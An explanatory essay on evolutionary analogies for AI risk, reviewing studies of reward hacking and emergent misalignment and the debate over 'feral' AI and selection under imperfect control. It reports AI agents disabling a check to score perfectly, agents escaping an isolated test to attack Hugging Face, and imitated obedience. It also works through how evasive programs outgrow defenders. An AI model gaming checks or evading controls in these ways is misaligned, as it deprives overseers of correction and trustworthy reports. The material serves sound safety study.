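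The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. In human writing, people who cheat against the rules tend to do other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat probably picks up some of that behaviour as well. Permission probably reduces this effect because cheating that is allowed doesn't imply a bad character.

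The same rewarded behaviour led to very different dispositions, depending on a few words of instruction. That supports the basic worry, since the reward did not determine what the model became. But evolution has no equivalent to the remedy of changing the instructions. The study also started from documents about cheating and tasks with known flaws, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

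In January 2026, Jan Betley and his colleagues reported in *Nature* a similar spread from a narrower cause. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the figure was about 50 per cent. However, the effect can be easy to reverse. OpenAI reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour in such a model.

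Results published the same month as the *Nature* paper are more encouraging. Cameron Tice and his colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied what the training text said about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned choices on their tests from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents in which they behaved badly raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. These were small models answering test questions, so the results may not carry over to a powerful agent deciding what to do unsupervised. Still, the experiment shows that developers can influence a model's dispositions through its training text, a method that dog breeders don't have.

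### How much still rests on evolution

The modest version of the argument is that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Humans are a real example, whatever we call the relation between us and our genes. But CoinRun shows the same mismatch in a machine, where people can inspect and change its cause, so this version no longer needs evolution as evidence.

A stronger version of the argument is that such a mismatch is likely in advanced AI. The human case is weak evidence for this. Suppose you have no idea how often selection leads to mismatched goals, so you treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. Your expected rate is then one half, and observing a single mismatch raises it to two thirds. Even this modest increase assumes that human evolution is as informative as a case of AI training would be, which is doubtful because the methods differ.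 The experiments on language models are more relevant, and they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the details of training.

The strongest version of the argument, in which good behaviour collapses once a system becomes capable enough, rests on Soares's claim that skills converge and goals don't. Someone can accept that claim while rejecting everything he says about apes. Byrnes comes close to this position. He argued against the evolution analogy in 2021, but was still mostly pessimistic after reviewing the whole debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* in January 2025.

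## Who decides which machines are copied

Training shapes what a model does, but the models that people or other programs copy most become common. A trait that leads to more copies can spread even if no developer wanted it. Whether this makes AI dangerous depends largely on who controls the copying.

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described three kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as faster horses, and chooses parents accordingly. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals, and the breed changes over generations without anyone intending it. In natural selection, nobody chooses which animals breed. All three meet Lewontin's conditions, but they can produce very different animals.

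Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral.

Godfrey-Smith proposed in a 2009 book that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich applied this idea to AI in *The Selfish Machine?*. In a clear case of Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but not perfect, changes are mostly small, offspring inherit from only one or two parents, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. An empire that grows by conquest is a marginal case because it has no clear moments of reproduction. AI development is also marginal, because companies borrow ideas from all their rivals and a new model may replace the old design entirely.

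Boudry and Friederich think the most important question is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can use foresight when they propose changes or when they choose among the results, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choice more important. Breeders, for example, produced poodles by choosing which dogs to mate, even though the mutations were random.

### Competition as a selector

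The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between developers already selects for dangerous traits. His argument has two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

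By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person. The definition is so broad that the conclusion covers everything from ordinary automation to deliberate deceit.

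To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. Other companies then copy the more successful agent. Or suppose that one agent is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. After a few years, the second is more likely to still be running, although nobody wanted an agent that was hard to switch off.

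Hendrycks also sees a trend in which developers accept systems that are harder to understand in exchange for greater capability. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, which made them more capable but much harder to understand.

Hendrycks concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even though people choose which models to build and sell, much as breeders choose animals. He rejects the distinction between breeding and natural selection here because a manager who has to keep up with rivals doesn't choose the system she would ideally want. He allows that global coordination could weaken the competition, and natural selection with it.

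### Dogs and airlines

Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first premise is plausible for blind selection, the kind that shaped lions, but the second is plausible only if the term also covers selection by people. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the term in the same sense.

Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution, everything depends on what the breeders want. Dogs vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds became meek because owners killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them.

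On one view, AI has been domesticated so far. People decided to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Developers also generally try to weed out models that seem deceitful or power-seeking. But domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous, either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully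 understand how it works.

The original argument does change the meaning of its main term, but Hendrycks could repair it by dropping the word "natural" and asking which traits lead to more copies, whoever makes them. Passengers notice when a plane crashes, but a customer may not notice that an AI agent has exaggerated how much it helped. Hendrycks points out that seeming useful can promote a product as effectively as being useful. Domestication protects people from faults they can see and have a reason to reject, so the airlines' record is weak evidence about hidden faults.

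### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Szathmáry had helped draw up the list of major transitions in evolution, and the paper suggests that AI could bring about another. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

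This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find breeding much less reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI development with farming. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not help the animals escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them and get around their controls. They might therefore lose control of a system because they succeeded in making it more intelligent.

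Breeders of dogs and horses selected for behaviour, including tameness, which makes animals easier to control. AI developers similarly train their models to be obedient as well as clever. It is still unclear whether people can select for both traits at once, and whether they can tell an obedient model from one that convincingly imitates obedience.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the danger could arise before machines reach human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread.

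### Why imperfect control can select for escape

Bacteria that survive an antibiotic are often the ones that resist it, so heavy use of the drug makes resistance common. The *PNAS* paper applies this to AI. If people try to stop AI systems from copying themselves but don't fully succeed, the systems that remain will tend to be those best at evading the controls.

Suppose a million programs are copying themselves across a network, and ten of them have an inherited trait that helps them hide. Each week, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden kind. Each survivor then becomes ten. The ordinary programs shrink to a tenth of their number every week, while the hidden ones multiply by five:

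| Week | Ordinary programs | Hidden programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 100 | 6,250 |
| 8 | 0 | 3,900,000 |

After three weeks the number of programs is down by more than 99 per cent, and the defenders may think they have nearly won. By the eighth week there are almost four times as many programs as at the start.

Farmers who weed rice by hand have had a similar effect on barnyard grass. They pull up whatever looks like a weed, and some strains have evolved to look so much like young rice that weeders miss them. Ofria's digital organisms are another example, because they evolved to copy themselves slowly only when he was testing them.

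Imperfect control can be enough, although Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that control has to be perfect. Without the ten hidden programs, the same defenders would have wiped out the population in about seven weeks. Vaccination eradicated smallpox even though the vaccine did not protect everyone, because no variant evolved that could keep spreading among vaccinated people. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for a related reason. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, only about one in a trillion resists both.

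This last calculation assumes that the two kinds of resistance are independent. Two controls on AI might share a weakness, and a system that can plan, unlike bacteria, could look for it. Several different controls should still help, but less than in this calculation.

### Four populations of programs

Control over copying involves what starts it, what determines which copies multiply, and whether the copies differ in ways that they pass on. Existing programs combine these factors differently.

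| Programs | What starts the copying | What determines which multiply | How new inherited variants arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs' own instructions | Competition for memory and processor time | Random errors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A procedure that researchers wrote and run | Mainly scores on tests that people chose | Edits by the agents |
| Openly released models | Users and developers | The choices of many separate people | Further training and merging |
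| Computer viruses | The viruses' own instructions | Whether they spread and avoid removal | Mostly new versions that people write |

Only Tierra is a clear case of natural selection. Its parasites and cheats show that selection can produce selfish behaviour without any intelligence. But Tierra's programs could run only inside Ray's system, and he could erase them whenever he liked.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such systems are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because the agents also improve their own ability to write code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long version of his commentary in *PNAS*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that people still decide which agents have offspring, because people chose the benchmarks. He is right that this makes the process selective breeding. But people can choose the criterion and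 still be unhappy with what it selects. One of the system's agents got a perfect score by disabling the check it was supposed to pass.

Computer viruses are feral, because they copy themselves without permission. But most don't mutate, so Boudry and Friederich count them as only marginally Darwinian. Programs that escape human control evolve by natural selection only if they also vary and pass on their differences.

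Even escaped AI systems that vary might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent ones would plan their successors rather than leave them to chance. Natural selection would then matter less, but people would have no particular reason to feel safer.

#### Would feral AI be a catastrophe?

Boudry expects that some AI systems will go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and be hard to eliminate. He compares them to computer viruses. Virus writers find new tricks, defenders learn to block them, and for decades neither side has won for good. He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

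The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but a traditional virus can't study a defence and work out a new attack, as a capable AI agent might. Parasites are less reassuring than Boudry suggests. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has probably driven dozens of species to extinction in the past half-century, mostly after reaching animals that had never encountered it, just as people have never encountered feral AI. Boudry mentions another exception, the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction. He thinks it doesn't apply here because feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. This assumes that the domesticated systems are capable enough and stay on our side.

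### Does ability bring a drive to dominate?

Boudry's main objection to the *PNAS* paper is that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire to escape. Engineers have spent decades improving chess programs, which now far outplay every human but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection.

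Many AI researchers would name a third source, which they call instrumental convergence. Soares's worry that a system might resist being switched off in order to finish its task is based on this idea. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry considers the idea speculative because it assumes that an AI system pursues its goals the way an animal does.

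In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry separates two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature carries its drives from one situation to the next, and most of them serve its survival or reproduction. A program's goal is a narrow target that applies only while it does a task. A language model that no one is using doesn't want anything. When a model seems to deceive someone, Boudry thinks it is usually continuing a story the way its training text suggests, and its survival doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

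Chess programs support him up to a point, because they show that great ability in one field doesn't automatically produce a wish for power. But a chess program can only make chess moves. It has no information about its operators and no means of affecting them, so we can infer little from its good behaviour about an agent that can write code and use the internet. Such an agent might cause trouble even without drives like an animal's, if getting around a restriction made a task easier to finish.

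A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a case from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Boudry could point out that this is a narrow goal, with no sign of a general drive to dominate, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry could reply that the controls failed anyway. On this evidence, the *PNAS* paper's concern about intelligence holds even if Boudry is right about drives, because it depends only on agents being able to escape and having some occasion to do so.

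### Many breeders at once

When a company releases a model's parameters openly, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model, train it further, merge it with others and publish the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". One company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and adversaries may favour those best at attacking.

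Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced most crops and breeds without a central plan. If someone trains a model to commit fraud, the harm comes from that person's intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes largely from companies that designed them to be addictive. He also thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same dangerous character. Dog breeders wanted different things and produced very different dogs.

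The last point holds for traits on which people's wishes differ, but not for a trait that nearly everyone's criteria favor. Wild wheat, barley and rice scatter their seeds when ripe. Early farmers gathered mostly the grains that had stayed on the plant and sowed some of them the next year, so in all three crops, plants that hold on to their seeds became the norm. Many separate farmers all selected for this trait, probably without ever planning to, a process Darwin called unconscious selection.

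An AI model that people find hard to give up could spread in a similar way. If many developers each built on whichever assistant was most popular, and users stayed longest with assistants that flattered them, flattery would spread through the whole population of assistants even if no developer wanted it. Although nobody would have chosen that overall result, calling it natural selection would be misleading, because every copy involves a human choice.

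That result needn't make the systems harder to control. Unconscious selection made crops more dependent on people, because plants that keep their seeds can hardly reproduce without farmers. Whether many selectors are dangerous depends on which traits they all happen to reward, and we can't infer those traits from the number of selectors.

### The reply of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry briefly answered Boudry's commentary in *Reply to Boudry* (*PNAS*, 2 July 2026). They argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and testing behaviour can miss rare disasters.

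Developers who choose which models to copy by testing them can miss rare failures. A model that fails catastrophically once in a million uses will pass 3,000 tests in a row 99.7 per cent of the time. If people then use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry answers, correctly, that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder who misjudges a dog ends up with one dangerous dog and perhaps some puppies, while a developer who misjudges a model may release millions of copies with the same flaw.

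Müller and colleagues argue that the threat may be close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to last, vary and compete somewhere that people did not control, and the experiments do not show that they would.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. They add that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that avoiding a technology can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power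 led to more deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. But he accepts that the threat of an irreversible catastrophe might justify special caution.

The Rio wording is easier to defend than the stronger rule in the reply, because "cost-effective" requires someone to estimate the costs. A rule based only on the worst case gives no guidance if either choice could end in disaster, as might happen if people needed AI to stop some other catastrophe.

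### Keeping control of the copying

The *PNAS* paper proposes three kinds of safeguard. The first is to restrict replication, so that an AI system can't copy itself without permission. The second is to treat variants of a model as genetic material and track what each one passes on. The third is to change what gets rewarded, so that deceptive or uncontrollable systems have fewer descendants. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

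An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, proposed something similar for robots that evolve. They would reproduce only at one or a few centres, where people could limit their numbers, test new ones before releasing them and stop the process with a kill switch. This suits robots because building one takes a factory, but any computer with enough memory can copy software. Absolute central control over AI models would therefore rule out releasing their parameters openly, so small companies and independent researchers would lose access to the models.

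A letter that *PNAS* published on 10 July 2026 accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but says that regulators can't enforce it without measurable thresholds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have them check five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

1. whether it can start new copies or instances of itself
2. whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit
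3. whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting its code or merging models
4. whether anything favours some variants over others, such as test scores, popularity or success at avoiding detection
5. whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions

The list distinguishes systems that a test of ability alone would group together. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties to some degree, but its agents had little access to the outside world in the experiments. An office assistant with a lasting memory and a web browser has the second and fifth, but may have no way to start copies of itself. Either could become more worrying by gaining a property it now lacks, even if its language model stayed the same.

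Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of each system's lineage, including changes to its instructions, memory and tools. Such records have already helped researchers catch the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its check. Before release, a system would have to meet fixed conditions. For example, it could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

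These conditions are clearer than a general call for control, but they don't measure how readily a system could evolve. The letter doesn't specify how much inherited memory is too much, or how strong a selection pressure must be to matter. Experiments would have to determine both.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so he and his opponents agree about the most dangerous case. These proposals are all harder to apply to openly released models. Rana and Singh want every variant of an agent to carry a signature that its developer can revoke. That can work while the agent runs on the developer's computers, but someone who has downloaded the model can remove the signature and keep making copies.
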